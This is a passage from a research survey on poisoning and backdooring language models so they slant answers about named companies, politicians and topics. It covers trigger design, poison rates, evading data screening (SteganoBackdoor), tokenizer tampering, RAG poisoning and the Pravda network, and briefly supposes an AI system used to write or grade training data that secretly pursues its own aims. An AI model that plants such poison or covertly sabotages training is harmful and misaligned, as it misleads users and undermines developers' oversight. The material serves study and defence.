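Two years earlier, *Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors* (2021), the first version of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's work, had described data poisoning as impractical for a new product or an unknown politician. No suitable text would exist, so the attacker would have to write large amounts of it by hand. That obstacle had largely disappeared by the time of the Alpaca experiments, because a commercial model could write the slanted answers.

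Yan and colleagues also tested how well fair text about a name counteracts poison, which the 250-document experiments couldn't show. They kept the number of poisoned examples about Biden at about 260 and added ordinary questions about him with fair answers. With none added, 44.5% of the model's answers were negative. The share fell to 29% with 130 fair examples, 21.5% with 260 and 13% with 520. Fair text about a name therefore dilutes the poison, but a clear effect remained even with twice as much fair text as poison.

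How much dilution an attacker faces depends on the stage of training. Biden is one of the most written-about people in the world, yet only seven of Alpaca's 52,000 original examples mentioned him. An attacker who can reach the fine-tuning data gets most of the advantages of a rare trigger while using a common name, as in Kurita and colleagues' test of company names.

### Why OpenAI was easier to steer than abortion

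The poison added 66 percentage points of negative answers about OpenAI, but only 22 about abortion. Yan and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from pretraining. People have argued about abortion for decades, so the model was trained on a lot of text about it. OpenAI was a fairly recent subject with less text, so the model's answers about it should be easier to change.

This is plausible, and it would matter a lot for judging which organisations are at risk, but it is a guess based on three topics. The results fit another explanation at least as well, which is that Alpaca may simply have copied the tone of the poisoned answers. The poisoned Alpaca was about as negative on each topic as text-davinci-003, which wrote those answers, was when told to be negative. Text-davinci-003 tended not to criticise abortion, which presumably made its poisoned answers on that topic milder. If Alpaca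 copied them, the topics differ because of the poison, and Alpaca's earlier knowledge matters much less.

The positive results don't fit the pretraining explanation well either. Poisoning raised the share of positive answers about abortion by 37.5 points, more than for either of the other topics. This is partly because clean Alpaca was already positive about Biden and OpenAI more than 80% of the time, which left little room for an increase. As a share of the possible increase, the rise was about the same for abortion (58%) and Biden (60%), and largest for OpenAI (83%). Answers about OpenAI were therefore easy to steer in both directions, while answers about abortion were hard to steer only in the negative direction.

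Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, where they repeated the attack on Llama-2, a Meta model from 2023, using slanted answers written by GPT-4. A newer OpenAI model scored how negative each of Llama-2's answers was, from 0 to 1. When 5% of the training examples were poisoned, the average score was 0.51 for OpenAI, 0.45 for Biden and 0.25 for abortion, the same order as before. But when GPT-4 wrote the poisoned answers in a different format, the scores were 0.53, 0.53 and 0.52. Changing the format shouldn't have closed the gap if abortion were hard to steer because of what Llama-2 had read in pretraining.

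### Triggers defined by meaning and by form

Das and colleagues mainly wanted to compare triggers defined by meaning, which fire whenever a request is about a topic, however the user phrases it, with triggers defined by form, which fire when certain words appear. Their form-based attacks used ordinary words such as "truck", "honestly" and "btw", but the requests were still about Biden, OpenAI or abortion. They therefore compared a topic alone with the same topic plus an extra word.

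They assumed that the attacker builds the model and then offers it to others, and so can poison as much of the training data as they like. They therefore used poison rates from 5% to 100% of examples. The table shows the average negativity score over the three topics at rates of 5%, 33% and 50%, for the simpler version of each attack. It leaves out 100% because at that rate there are no clean examples to teach the model when to behave normally.

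| Method | Trigger | Source of the slanted answers | Average negativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | None | None | 0.13 |
| Composite Backdoor Attack | Topic and several words | Llama-2 | 0.18 |
| EmbedX | Topic and a word | Llama-2 | 0.22 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | Topic | Llama-2 | 0.14 |
| Preference training | Topic | Llama-2 | 0.28 |
| Virtual prompt injection | Topic | GPT-4 | 0.37 |

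Das and colleagues conclude that triggers defined by meaning are generally more effective for negative slants. The averages support this, but the results for individual methods are less consistent. Virtual prompt injection did best, and the researchers suspect that this is because GPT-4 wrote its training answers. Fine-tuning on Llama-2's own slanted answers, the closest equivalent without GPT-4, had almost no effect.

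Preference training did better, but partly by damaging the model. Its highest score, 0.61 for Biden at a 5% poison rate, came from a model whose accuracy on a standard multiple-choice exam had fallen from 46% to 21%, which is worse than guessing among four options. Nobody is likely to adopt such a model. The study shows that an attacker doesn't need a special word and that the quality of the slanted answers matters a great deal. It doesn't show that a topic alone is a better trigger than a topic with an extra word.

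No method made Llama-2 much more positive. The best score was 0.10, compared with 0.13 for the clean model. Das and colleagues found that Llama-2 assigned lower probability to their positive training answers than to the negative ones, and they suggest that this makes a positive slant harder to learn. Their scale also measures praise poorly. It scores any answer without negativity as 0, so a shift from neutral to enthusiastic answers about OpenAI would barely change the result.

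### What makes a name worth choosing

These works never set out a list of criteria for choosing a name, but their arguments and results imply several.

The case for name triggers depends on users mentioning the name often, because otherwise the backdoor will seldom do anything. The name also needs to be specific. Wan and colleagues consider name-triggered attacks dangerous partly because the model behaves normally on most inputs, and a vague name would weaken this advantage. "Apple iPhone" refers to one product, but "Apple" alone would also trigger the backdoor on questions about fruit. Several triggers that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov drew at random would work poorly for an attacker because they are too vague. Millions of people are called Michael, and "Prime Minister" refers to a different person in each country and after many elections.

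The name's reputation must also be open to change. This depends partly on how positive the model already is. Clean Alpaca was positive about OpenAI in 82% of its answers, so a company in that position can gain at most 18 points by promoting itself, while a hostile rival can lower the figure by up to 82. Promotion can achieve more for a subject that the model describes less positively. If the pretraining explanation for the OpenAI result is right, the scope for change also depends on how much the model has already read about the name.

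Finally, an attack is realistic only if someone would benefit from it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trace "spin" from political campaigns to corporate public relations and treat names as its usual targets. Yan and colleagues assume that high profits would attract attackers, but they don't estimate those profits. Das and colleagues consider a model builder who wants to change public opinion for ideological reasons. A builder could also put the slant in the instructions that accompany every conversation, but Yan and colleagues point out that users can sometimes extract those instructions, and that a backdoor leaves no such text to find.

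An attacker needs a name that users mention often and whose reputation is easy to change, but these requirements conflict. Quellmark, the invented maker of bicycle locks, would be easy to slander because the model knows little about it, but hardly anyone would ask about it. Many people ask about Biden, but the web has so much text about him that his reputation would be harder to change. By this reasoning, the best target is a name that has become popular faster than people have written about it, such as a new product or a newly prominent politician. OpenAI was in roughly that position when Meta trained the first Llama model. Much more has been written about OpenAI since, so the 66-point shift found for it in 2023 is a poor guide to how easily someone could steer a current model's answers about the company.

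A name's reputation doesn't matter if the name only selects the victims, as "anthropic" does in Hu and colleagues' file paths.

### Names that researchers chose for convenience

A sceptic can reply that researchers use famous names because readers recognise them, so the names in their papers are not evidence of what attackers would do. This objection has good support. Wan and colleagues describe James Bond as an "arbitrary stand-in trigger phrase". Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov avoided controversial examples and ran most of their tests on "Bolshevik", which a public relations firm is unlikely to promote. Das and colleagues studied Biden, OpenAI and abortion because data for those topics were already public. The same topics therefore appear in two studies because researchers copied an earlier choice, much as they did with the letter pairs in the work on rare strings.

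Choosing names arbitrarily is mostly a strength when testing whether names can work as triggers. If researchers had searched for the names that gave the best results, their success rates would be misleading. Wallace and colleagues say they didn't cherry-pick their phrases. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's random draw is better still, because it shows that the effect doesn't depend on one lucky word and that results can vary from 8.4 points for David Attenborough to 29.5 for Mozilla.

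The objection is much stronger against the claim that attackers would actually choose names as triggers. The argument for that claim is based on attackers' incentives and on what different users type, and the experiments can't strengthen it. Only Yan and colleagues selected their topics because slanted answers about them would matter, and they tested only one person, one company and one political issue. The real cases of poisoning that Wallace and colleagues cite are attacks on Gmail's spam filter and on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post abuse in 2016. Neither was an attempt to change what a system said about a particular company or politician.

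## The view that a name can be targeted without any trigger

A company that wants a language model to recommend its printers to every customer has little use for a backdoor, which would hide the recommendation behind a secret word. On this view, the attacker only has to repeat a claim often enough in the training data, and the model will learn it the same way it learns true claims.

The attack is simpler than a backdoor because the attacker doesn't have to teach the model when to behave normally. But it also gives the attacker less control, because anyone, including the rival company, can discover the claim by asking the model, and the attacker can't switch it off.

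### Planting a preference between two companies

The main evidence is the belief manipulation experiment in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. Zhang and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens from a public collection of training text. Poison made up 0.1% of tokens. They then turned each model into an assistant through instruction tuning and preference training, neither of which used poison.

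The poison covered 100 pairs of names. Half were competing companies or products, such as HP and Epson, Boeing and Airbus, or Netflix and Amazon Prime Video, and the researchers chose at random which side to favour. The other half were factual comparisons, and there they always promoted the false answer, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. They used GPT-4o to write 50 questions for each pair, put 40 in the poison with the answer they wanted, and kept 10 for testing. The models therefore couldn't have memorised the test questions, although these involved the same two names as the poison.

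The researchers trained a separate model for each kind of attack, so all 100 pairs seem to have shared 100 million tokens of poison. If split equally, that is about a million tokens per pair, or 0.001% of the training data. With only 40 short exchanges per pair, the model must have encountered each exchange hundreds of times. The poison consisted of chats between a user and an assistant, not articles or reviews. The experiment is therefore good evidence that repeated answers can plant a preference, but weaker evidence about the effect of ordinary publicity.

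### Measuring the preference by swapping names

Suppose an attacker wants a model to favour Quellmark, the invented lock maker, over an invented rival, Dornholt. A tester writes a question and two answers, identical except that the company names are swapped. One answer might be "Quellmark's locks are lighter than Dornholt's" and the other "Dornholt's locks are lighter than Quellmark's". Both contain the same words, so neither has an advantage from being shorter or using more common words.

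The tester calculates the probability that the model assigns to each answer, then counts how often the answer favouring Quellmark is the more probable one. For $N$ questions, the score is

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\,p(a_i \mid q_i) > p(b_i \mid q_i)\,\right]$$

Here $q_i$ is a question, $a_i$ is the answer that favours Quellmark and $b_i$ is the same answer with the names swapped. The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

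The table gives made-up results for four questions. Each ratio is the probability of the answer favouring Quellmark divided by the probability of the swapped answer, so a ratio above 1 counts towards the score.

| Question | Ratio in the clean model | Ratio in the poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Whose locks are harder to cut? | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Whose locks are cheaper? | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Whose locks are lighter? | 0.6 | 0.9 |
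| Whose guarantee is longer? | 1.1 | 1.4 |

The clean model favours Quellmark on two of the four questions, a score of 50%, which is the result expected by chance. The poisoned model favours it on three, a score of 75%, so the poison accounts for 25 percentage points.

The poison raised all four ratios, but only the first crossed 1 and changed the score. The ratio for the third question rose by half without changing the score, whereas a shift from 0.99 to 1.01 would have counted in full. The score therefore shows how often the model's preference switches from one answer to the other, but not how strong the preference is. It also doesn't show what the model would write if a user asked the question, because both answers might be improbable. Perhaps the model usually replies that both companies make good locks.

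A clean model seldom scores exactly 50% on a pair of real companies, for instance because one of them is better known. Graf and colleagues reused this measure with three pairs of companies, and their clean models scored between 51.3% and 56.5%. Zhang and colleagues chose the favoured side at random for 50 pairs, which should bring the average closer to 50%. For the factual comparisons, 50% is the wrong reference point, because a clean model that has learned the heights of mountains should rarely prefer the false answer.

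### Comparison with backdoors in the same study

Zhang and colleagues planted preferences for both companies and facts, and these persisted through instruction tuning and preference training. They report the size of the effect only in charts, on a scale that ends at 25 percentage points.

They also planted three backdoors at the same poison rate of 0.1% of tokens.

| Attack | Secret trigger | What the researchers measured | Result after post-training |
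|---|---|---|---|
| Producing nonsense | Yes | Share of answers that were nonsense | Up to 100% |
| Revealing the prompt | Yes | Share of the prompt that the model repeated | Above 1 billion parameters, more than a hand-written attack obtained from clean models |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | Share of answers that were unsafe | No measurable increase |
| Belief manipulation | No | Share of comparisons favouring the chosen side | A consistent increase |

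The planted preferences look much weaker than the nonsense backdoor, partly because a score that starts near 50% has less room to rise than one that starts near 0%. The nonsense backdoor also used the full 100 million tokens of poison, about a hundred times as many as each pair of names.

A further test partly corrects for this difference. The researchers cut the poison for the nonsense backdoor to 0.001% of tokens, about the same amount as for one pair of names, and the backdoor still clearly survived post-training. Nonsense therefore seems easier to plant than a preference between two companies. The researchers didn't test belief manipulation at lower rates, so the experiment doesn't show how little poison a preference needs.

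The failure of the harmful-compliance backdoor is no evidence that planted beliefs survive safety training better than backdoors do, because this backdoor had never worked properly. The version of the paper published in 2025 reports that the models couldn't reliably give coherent answers to harmful requests even before safety training. It withdraws the 2024 preprint's explanation that safety training had overwritten the backdoor.

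The name-swap score only compares ready-made answers, but the paper also includes a few answers the models wrote themselves. After post-training, the poisoned 7-billion-parameter model wrote that Texas is slightly smaller than California and gave their areas as 121,500 and 126,500 square miles. Both figures are wrong, and Texas is about 60% larger. This is one example the researchers chose, so it shows that a planted belief can affect written answers but not how often this happens.

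These models were also less capable than a normal model of their size, since the researchers trained them on only about 5% of the original dataset. The largest clean model averaged 51% on eight standard tests, compared with 63% for the fully trained version. A model trained on more text about Texas or printers might be harder to poison, although the experiment didn't test this.

### Names that the model inserts in its answers

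A company may also want a model to bring up its name when users ask about something else. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested this by poisoning preference training. They used a public dataset from Anthropic with 160,800 training examples, each containing a conversation, a preferred answer and a rejected one. They poisoned 3% of the examples, or about 4,800, by having a commercial model work a chosen name into the preferred answer.

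The researchers chose the names Tesla, Starbucks and Trump, and also tested the topic of immigration. These names were meant to appear only in the model's answer, unlike the company names in belief manipulation. The trigger was a separate sentence, "What do you think?", which they added to the end of the user's message.

They measure attack success as the share of answers that contain the name when the trigger is present, minus the share for a clean model. The table summarises results for 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

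| Inserted name or topic | Lowest (points) | Median (points) | Highest (points) | Model with the highest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 0.4 | 4.0 | 77.4 | Qwen-2.5-14b |
| Trump | 1.3 | 19.6 | 95.9 | Llama-2-7b |
| Starbucks | 0.4 | 18.4 | 97.5 | Qwen-1.5-14b |
| Immigration | 0.1 | 31.6 | 82.3 | Qwen-1.5-14b |

The attack's success varied widely between names, even within the same model. Llama-2-7b inserted Trump and Starbucks in about 95% of answers, but Tesla in only about 4%. Fu and colleagues suggest that this may depend on how often a clean model already uses the name. The counts in the training data don't fit a simple version of this idea. Tesla and Starbucks were both very rare, appearing in 56 and 38 preferred answers, but the median result for Starbucks was more than four times as high.

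The choice of trigger could matter far more than the name. In Llama-3-8b, the result for Tesla was 5.6 points with the trigger "What do you think?" and 6.7 with "please", but 93.6 with "energy saving mode" and 96.6 with "SUDO". Fu and colleagues observe that triggers tend to work better when they don't fit the surrounding text. The low results for Tesla are therefore poor evidence that the company would be hard to promote.

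They also varied the poison rate from 0.01% to 5% of examples and concluded that even a minimal amount can substantially change a model's behaviour. Their own fitted formulas suggest otherwise. For Tesla in Llama-3-8b, the formula is

$$\ln f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

where $f$ is the share of answers that mention Tesla and $r$ is the poison rate, both as fractions. With no poison, this predicts mentions in about 0.06% of answers. The prediction is still only 0.25% at a poison rate of 1%, then rises to 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. A small amount of poison has almost no effect in this case.

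The inserted names could also make answers worse. A commercial model judged answers from the clean Qwen-1.5-14b more helpful than the dataset's preferred answers 58% of the time. This fell to 34% when Qwen was poisoned to insert Starbucks and 26% when it was poisoned to insert Trump. The attack success measure counts only whether a name appears, so a clumsy mention counts as much as a convincing recommendation.

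An advertiser would probably prefer an attack that needs no trigger. The study didn't test one, but its result for Llama-2-13b comes close. The model mentioned Starbucks about 25 points more often than a clean model when the trigger was present, and about 16 points more often without it. Fu and colleagues count the increase without the trigger as poor stealth, but it would be a success for a company that wants free advertising.

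### Whether the subject of a question is a trigger

Zhang and colleagues list belief manipulation as having no trigger because it affects any user who asks about the chosen comparison. But the user still has to ask about it, and other researchers would call a similar condition a trigger. Even a single paper can use the word in two ways.

In one of its attacks, *ToxScreen* fine-tuned models to write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he was the subject. The paper calls this "entity steering" and describes it as having no lexical trigger, meaning the attacker adds no special word or phrase to the request. It also describes Musk as the trigger, but its general definition of a backdoor requires a trigger made of one or more tokens, which would exclude an attack that depends only on the subject.

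| Attack | What the request must contain | How researchers classify it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief manipulation by Zhang and colleagues | A question about the chosen comparison | No trigger |
| Entity steering in *ToxScreen* | Musk as a subject | No lexical trigger, but the entity is the trigger |
| Steering answers about Joe Biden, by Yan and colleagues | Biden as a subject | An identity trigger (Fendley and colleagues) or a trigger defined by meaning (Das and colleagues) |
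| Biden phrases in *ToxScreen* | A phrase referring to Biden, in a request about anything | A semantic backdoor |

The Musk and Biden steering attacks have the same basic setup, despite their different labels. In the attack with Biden phrases, however, the researchers added phrases such as "President Biden" to unrelated requests, so the requests didn't have to be about him.

If "trigger" means any subject that has to come up first, the word is too broad to be useful. A model names Paris as the capital of France only when France is relevant, but nobody would call France a trigger. A false belief about HP printers depends on its subject in the same way.

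The word "trigger" is more useful when a name changes behaviour unrelated to the named entity. In experiments by Wan and colleagues, the name James Bond acted as a trigger that made models misjudge product reviews. In belief manipulation, the slanted claim about a company is itself the planted behaviour, and there is no separate trigger.

Entity steering falls between these cases. The planted behaviour concerns Musk, as a planted belief would, but the researchers trained the models on neutral answers about other subjects to confine the hostility to him. Zhang and colleagues describe no such step for belief manipulation. This difference in training is more informative than whether a paper uses the word "trigger".

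### What the label changes for a tester

A tester looking for an ordinary trigger can add candidate words to unrelated requests and see whether the answers change. This can find a trigger such as James Bond, but it could easily miss a planted preference for HP, because adding "HP" to a request for a poem gives the model no reason to compare printers. To find that preference, the tester has to ask about the company itself, and also about printers without naming any company. A planted belief could affect the answers even when no company is named, whereas an attack that requires the company's name in the request could not.

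The tester can also describe a company or person without using the name. If the slant remains, it doesn't depend on the exact words. *ToxScreen* gives an example in which a question about Tesla's factories leads to criticism of Musk's management, although the question doesn't name him. But the researchers measured the attack's success on 60 requests that did name him, so the results don't show how often the subject alone produces the slant.

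Choosing a control is harder when the trigger is the subject of the question. With a rare-string trigger, the tester can ask the same question with and without the string and compare the answers, but removing the subject leaves a different question. A critical answer about a bank may reflect poisoning or the bank's real conduct, and a neutral answer about gardening doesn't help the tester tell which.

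In *ToxScreen*, between 55% and 100% of answers that discussed Musk were negative towards him, across six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The reported rate for requests that didn't mention him was 0% to 3%. This low rate is little reassurance, because the scoring counts only negativity towards Musk, and a request about something else would almost never produce that. A better control would be a clean model's answers to the same questions about Musk.

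A tester without a clean model can ask the same question about a rival company and compare the answers. But this comparison can't separate the effect of poisoning from real differences between the companies, such as one making better printers.

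## Who would target an organisation, and with what access

A name is a better trigger than a rare string for an attacker who wants other people to set off the attack, while a rare string suits one who controls the input. The choice therefore depends on the attacker's aim, but their access to the model's development limits what they can plant.

### Aims against an organisation

Most published attacks on names aim to change the target's reputation. A rival might pay to damage a company, or the company might pay to promote itself. Promotion is probably riskier, because anyone who discovers the poison will first suspect the company that benefits. Poisoning that produces criticism of a bank, by contrast, could be the work of any competitor, speculator or angry former customer.

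An attacker may instead want the model to stop answering questions about the organisation. A company with a past scandal might want this for its own name, and a rival would gain if a model left the company out of every comparison. In Wan and colleagues' second attack, which had a similar effect, models often answered with a single letter when a text contained the chosen name. A polite refusal would attract less attention than these one-letter answers. *Insider Training* (Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues) cites an earlier experiment in which training data with about 5% poison made models refuse too readily, but confining the refusals to one name is a further problem.

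An attacker may also want to harm an organisation only on its own systems, for example by making a coding agent install malicious software there but behave normally for everyone else. The organisation's name can serve as the trigger because its folders, code and documents already contain it, so the attacker doesn't have to insert it. In the closest published example, Hu and colleagues used file paths containing "anthropic". But any programmer who installs Anthropic's software library also gets a folder with that name, so the experiment shows that such a path can trigger an attack, not that the damage would stay inside one company. An internal project name would be more selective because it is rare in public text but appears every day inside the company, though outsiders seldom know such names.

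### What each attacker can change

| Attacker | What they can change | What they would want | Which trigger suits them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who posts on the web | Pages that a developer may collect for pretraining | To promote or damage a name for all users, or to hijack agents | A name or no trigger for opinion; a rare string for agents that read the attacker's pages |
| Paid data supplier | A small share of the training examples | To favour a client who pays for it | The client's name |
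| Insider at the developer | Whole datasets, and sometimes the rewards used in later training | To steer opinion, or to keep private control of the model | A name for opinion; a rare string for private control |
| Publisher of altered models | Every part of the model, including how it splits text into tokens | To mislead whoever adopts the model | A name if other people write the input; a rare string if the attacker does |

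Someone who posts on the web has the least control of the four, but doesn't need anyone's trust. They can't tell whether a developer will collect a page or keep it after filtering, and any single comment is unlikely to end up in the training data.

States can post far more than anyone else. For *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched CulturaX, a public training collection, for news that the Chinese government had scripted or a state-backed app had distributed. They found matching text in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the collection. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so other websites had evidently copied much of the material.

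To test the effect, they gave Llama-2-13b extra pretraining on these scripted articles and then ordinary English-language post-training. They asked the new model and the original the same questions in Chinese about China's leaders and political system. After 6,400 articles, the new model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, compared with about 50% if the two models were equally favourable. Extra training on random Chinese web text had a smaller effect in the same direction, so the scripted news can't account for the whole difference. Llama-2 had seen little Chinese text before, and the extra training didn't mix the articles with other material, so the result is weak evidence of how many articles would be enough in a normal training set.

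Waight and colleagues compare this mechanism to data poisoning, but point out that it doesn't require intent, and believe the influence so far has been unintentional. They think the argument also applies to companies, interest groups, religious denominations and any other institution that can make a lot of text easily available. For example, a company with a large press office could shape what models learn about it without intending to.

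### The bribed data supplier

*SteganoBackdoor* (Xue, Zhang and Xie, 2025) describes a hypothetical attacker who supplies training data. A company or public figure secretly pays this supplier to make a particular model favour them. The supplier can add a small number of examples and knows how the model splits text into tokens, but cannot influence how the developer screens the data, trains the model or deploys it.

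The trigger has to be the client's name, but the name is also a clue to who paid. Like Wallace and colleagues before them, Xue and colleagues therefore look for poisoned examples that don't contain the name. They want the examples to pass the developer's screening and to be hard to trace even if someone later notices the model's behaviour.

Researchers tested 26 combinations of model, trigger and dataset, using models with 120 million to 14 billion parameters and poisoning less than 1% of the training examples. The models had to sort text into categories, such as offensive and inoffensive posts. One trigger was Patek Philippe, a Swiss watchmaker. Poisoned examples that openly named the company worked more than 99% of the time without data screening and 40.3% of the time with it. Examples without the name worked more than 99% of the time in both cases, an unusually good result for the attacker.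 With the film character John Wick as the trigger, examples without the name worked 87.1% of the time before screening and 56.7% after it.

These tests do not closely match the bribery that motivates them. A watchmaker would gain little if a moderation system misjudged posts that mention it, and a label is much easier to change than an opinion. The method also requires the attacker to fine-tune a copy of the victim model on the developer's clean data. A contractor who delivers one batch of examples to a commercial developer would normally have neither the model nor the rest of the data.

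A bribed supplier might not need such an elaborate method. Yan and colleagues needed only 26 openly slanted examples to affect Alpaca's answers about Joe Biden, and a supplier who writes model answers could add that many by hand. But a reviewer who searched for the client's name would find them.

### Insiders

An insider can change much more than a supplier can. *Insider Training*, released without peer review, considers two kinds of insider. One is a dishonest employee who can edit the training data or the instructions for grading answers. The other is an AI system that the developer uses to write training data or grade answers, and that secretly pursues its own aims. Both know which defences the developer uses.

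Draganov and colleagues tried to make Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model, more positive about either the United Kingdom or turkeys. They did this during a training run with the innocent purpose of shortening the model's answers. In one attack, a grader rewarded short answers but also gave a point for praising the chosen subject and took one away for criticising it. Nobody outside the company training the model could tamper with rewards in this way. The researchers report that both this attack and one using poisoned examples worked, and that the effect grew with the poison rate. The poisoned share of the data ranged from 12.5% to 100%, far more than a web user or a single contractor could supply.

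Neither attack needed a secret trigger, because the aim was to influence anyone who asked about the subject. A rare string would be more useful to an insider who wants personal control of the model, because strangers could set off the planted behaviour if the trigger were an ordinary name.

An insider who wants to influence the public can also change the software around a finished model. Waight and colleagues mention such a case at xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok. xAI acknowledged that a change to Grok's response software had steered it towards a particular political topic. A change like this takes effect at once, but the insider's colleagues can find and reverse it just as quickly. Poisoned training data would take longer to work but be harder to undo.

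### The altered tokenizer

Kurita and colleagues showed what the publisher of a free model could do by tampering with its parameters. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models*, instead altered the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and passes a number for each one to the model. If someone changes the entry for a company's name in the tokenizer's dictionary, the model receives a different word in its place. The attacker doesn't train anything, so this isn't data poisoning, although the result can look similar to the user.

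In one test, Huang and colleagues used models that find names in news articles and label each one as an organisation, person, place or something else. They targeted USDA (the United States Department of Agriculture), Reuters and World Cup because these were the most frequent suitable names in their test data. The attack succeeded every time on all three models (BERT, GPT-2 and ALBERT), and the models' overall score for finding names fell by less than a quarter of a point. The perfect success rate follows almost directly from the design because, as the researchers note, the name is no longer there when the model processes the text. A variant that kept the name but made the model read extra words next to it succeeded between 80% and 92% of the time.

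Dilution isn't a problem for this attacker, because the altered tokenizer works equally well however often a name appears in the news. Frequent names are therefore better targets, since they come up more often.

The harm falls on whoever adopts the model. If a grain trader used it to pick out news about the USDA's crop reports, the trader would miss the reports, but the USDA would be unaffected. Huang and colleagues give similar examples, such as a streaming service whose recommendations get worse because its software no longer recognises certain films, and a government that misjudges public reaction to a policy. To harm the USDA's own systems, the attacker would have to persuade the USDA to install the model. An adopter can protect itself fairly easily by comparing the tokenizer with the original developer's copy.

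### Planting pages for search instead

A sceptic can object that an attacker who wants a chatbot to repeat a claim about a company doesn't need to poison the training data. Many chatbots search the web when a user asks a question, add the pages they find to the model's input, and base the answer on them. An attacker can publish a page, wait for search engines to list it, check whether the chatbot repeats the claim, and rewrite the page if it doesn't. Someone who poisons pretraining data has to wait for the developer to collect the page, train a model and release it, which can take many months. If the attack fails, the attacker won't know at which stage it failed.

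Companies already do a legal version of this. Consultants offer "generative engine optimisation", adapting a client's web content so that AI systems use it as a source more often. Carl Miller, a researcher at the British think tank Demos, says these consultants are quickly developing skills that hostile actors could use, though he doesn't accuse them of waging information warfare. *Mākslīgā intelekta čatboti citē Kremļa propagandu*, Lasi.lv's report on a Demos study from July 2026, quotes him.

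Demos tested five models on 50 claims published by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an organisation under EU and US sanctions that the Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin founded. According to Lasi.lv, 16.6% of the answers used the foundation's material in a way that could help to spread it, while 52% rejected the claims. OpenAI replied that the model Demos had tested was no longer in use and had only ever been available to developers. According to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026), Demos calls placing false material on credible-looking sites where chatbots will find it "RAG poisoning". RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering from retrieved documents. RAG poisoning does not change the training data.

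### The Pravda network

Much of the debate about real attacks concerns the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. In February 2024 the French agency VIGINUM exposed more than 190 of these sites, and the network published over 3.6 million articles that year, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual language model. The network collects its stories from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of writing its own, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

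In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, suggested that the network was mass-producing false stories to influence what language models write, a tactic it called "LLM grooming". The evidence for this intent was circumstantial. In *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*, the group recalls that the sites were so unpleasant for people to use that their main purpose seemed to be influencing automated systems. Its researchers were more cautious in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, writing only of a "potential intent".

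A month later NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, appeared to confirm the theory. It tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread, and reported that the chatbots repeated the stories in about a third of their answers.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute both this figure and the explanation. They object that NewsGuard didn't publish its full list of questions or its scoring rules, used obscure questions designed to get around safety filters, and counted answers that mentioned a false claim only to warn about it. In their own test, they asked ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 13 questions, each four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), and only four of those used them to support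 the claim.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to "data voids", which are subjects that reliable sources hardly cover. If a user asks about a detail that only Pravda sites mention, a search will find those sites. Almost all the citations came from such narrow questions, and hardly any came from questions about well-known false claims. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced citations across all kinds of questions.

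This last step is the weak point in their argument. A propagandist who understands data voids would choose obscure subjects because nobody else writes about them, so deliberate manipulation could produce the same pattern. They acknowledge that someone may create data voids artificially. They also asked only 13 questions, all in English and on a single day in April 2025, and they describe the study as preliminary. But their criticism of the one-third figure still holds. A company or government that relied on that figure would greatly overestimate how often an ordinary user receives a false answer.

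Larger studies from 2026 support neither explanation completely. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about the Latvian parliamentary election. In Russian, 34.6% of the answers cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of these citations, and most of the rest went to openly Russian state media and institutions. The share also didn't rise before the election, though a campaign might have caused it to. These findings count against grooming as the main cause. But hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects, which the data-void explanation doesn't predict. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues mainly blame how the assistants choose their sources.

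Data voids are still a serious risk where they exist. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large only on subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites covered and mainstream media didn't. Both models repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of 128 answers. Mistral presented the claims it repeated as true 48% of the time, compared with 28% for Claude. These are worst-case rates, because the subjects were chosen for having hardly any reliable coverage.

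Many small companies are in a similar position. For Quellmark, the invented lock maker, a single hostile page could be the most detailed source a chatbot finds. A rival would have little reason to bribe a data supplier when publishing one web page might be enough.

These studies mostly measured what chatbots found through search. A citation to a Pravda site shows that a search system retrieved the page, but not whether the model was trained on the network's articles. The dispute over grooming and data voids is therefore largely about search, although both sides also discuss training data.

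### What training offers an attacker

An attacker might still prefer to poison the training data because the effect lasts longer, leaves no visible source, and can affect models that don't search. DFRLab, an Atlantic Council research group that studies online manipulation, argues in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) that a developer can block a website from search results but has no similar remedy for text that a model has already learned.

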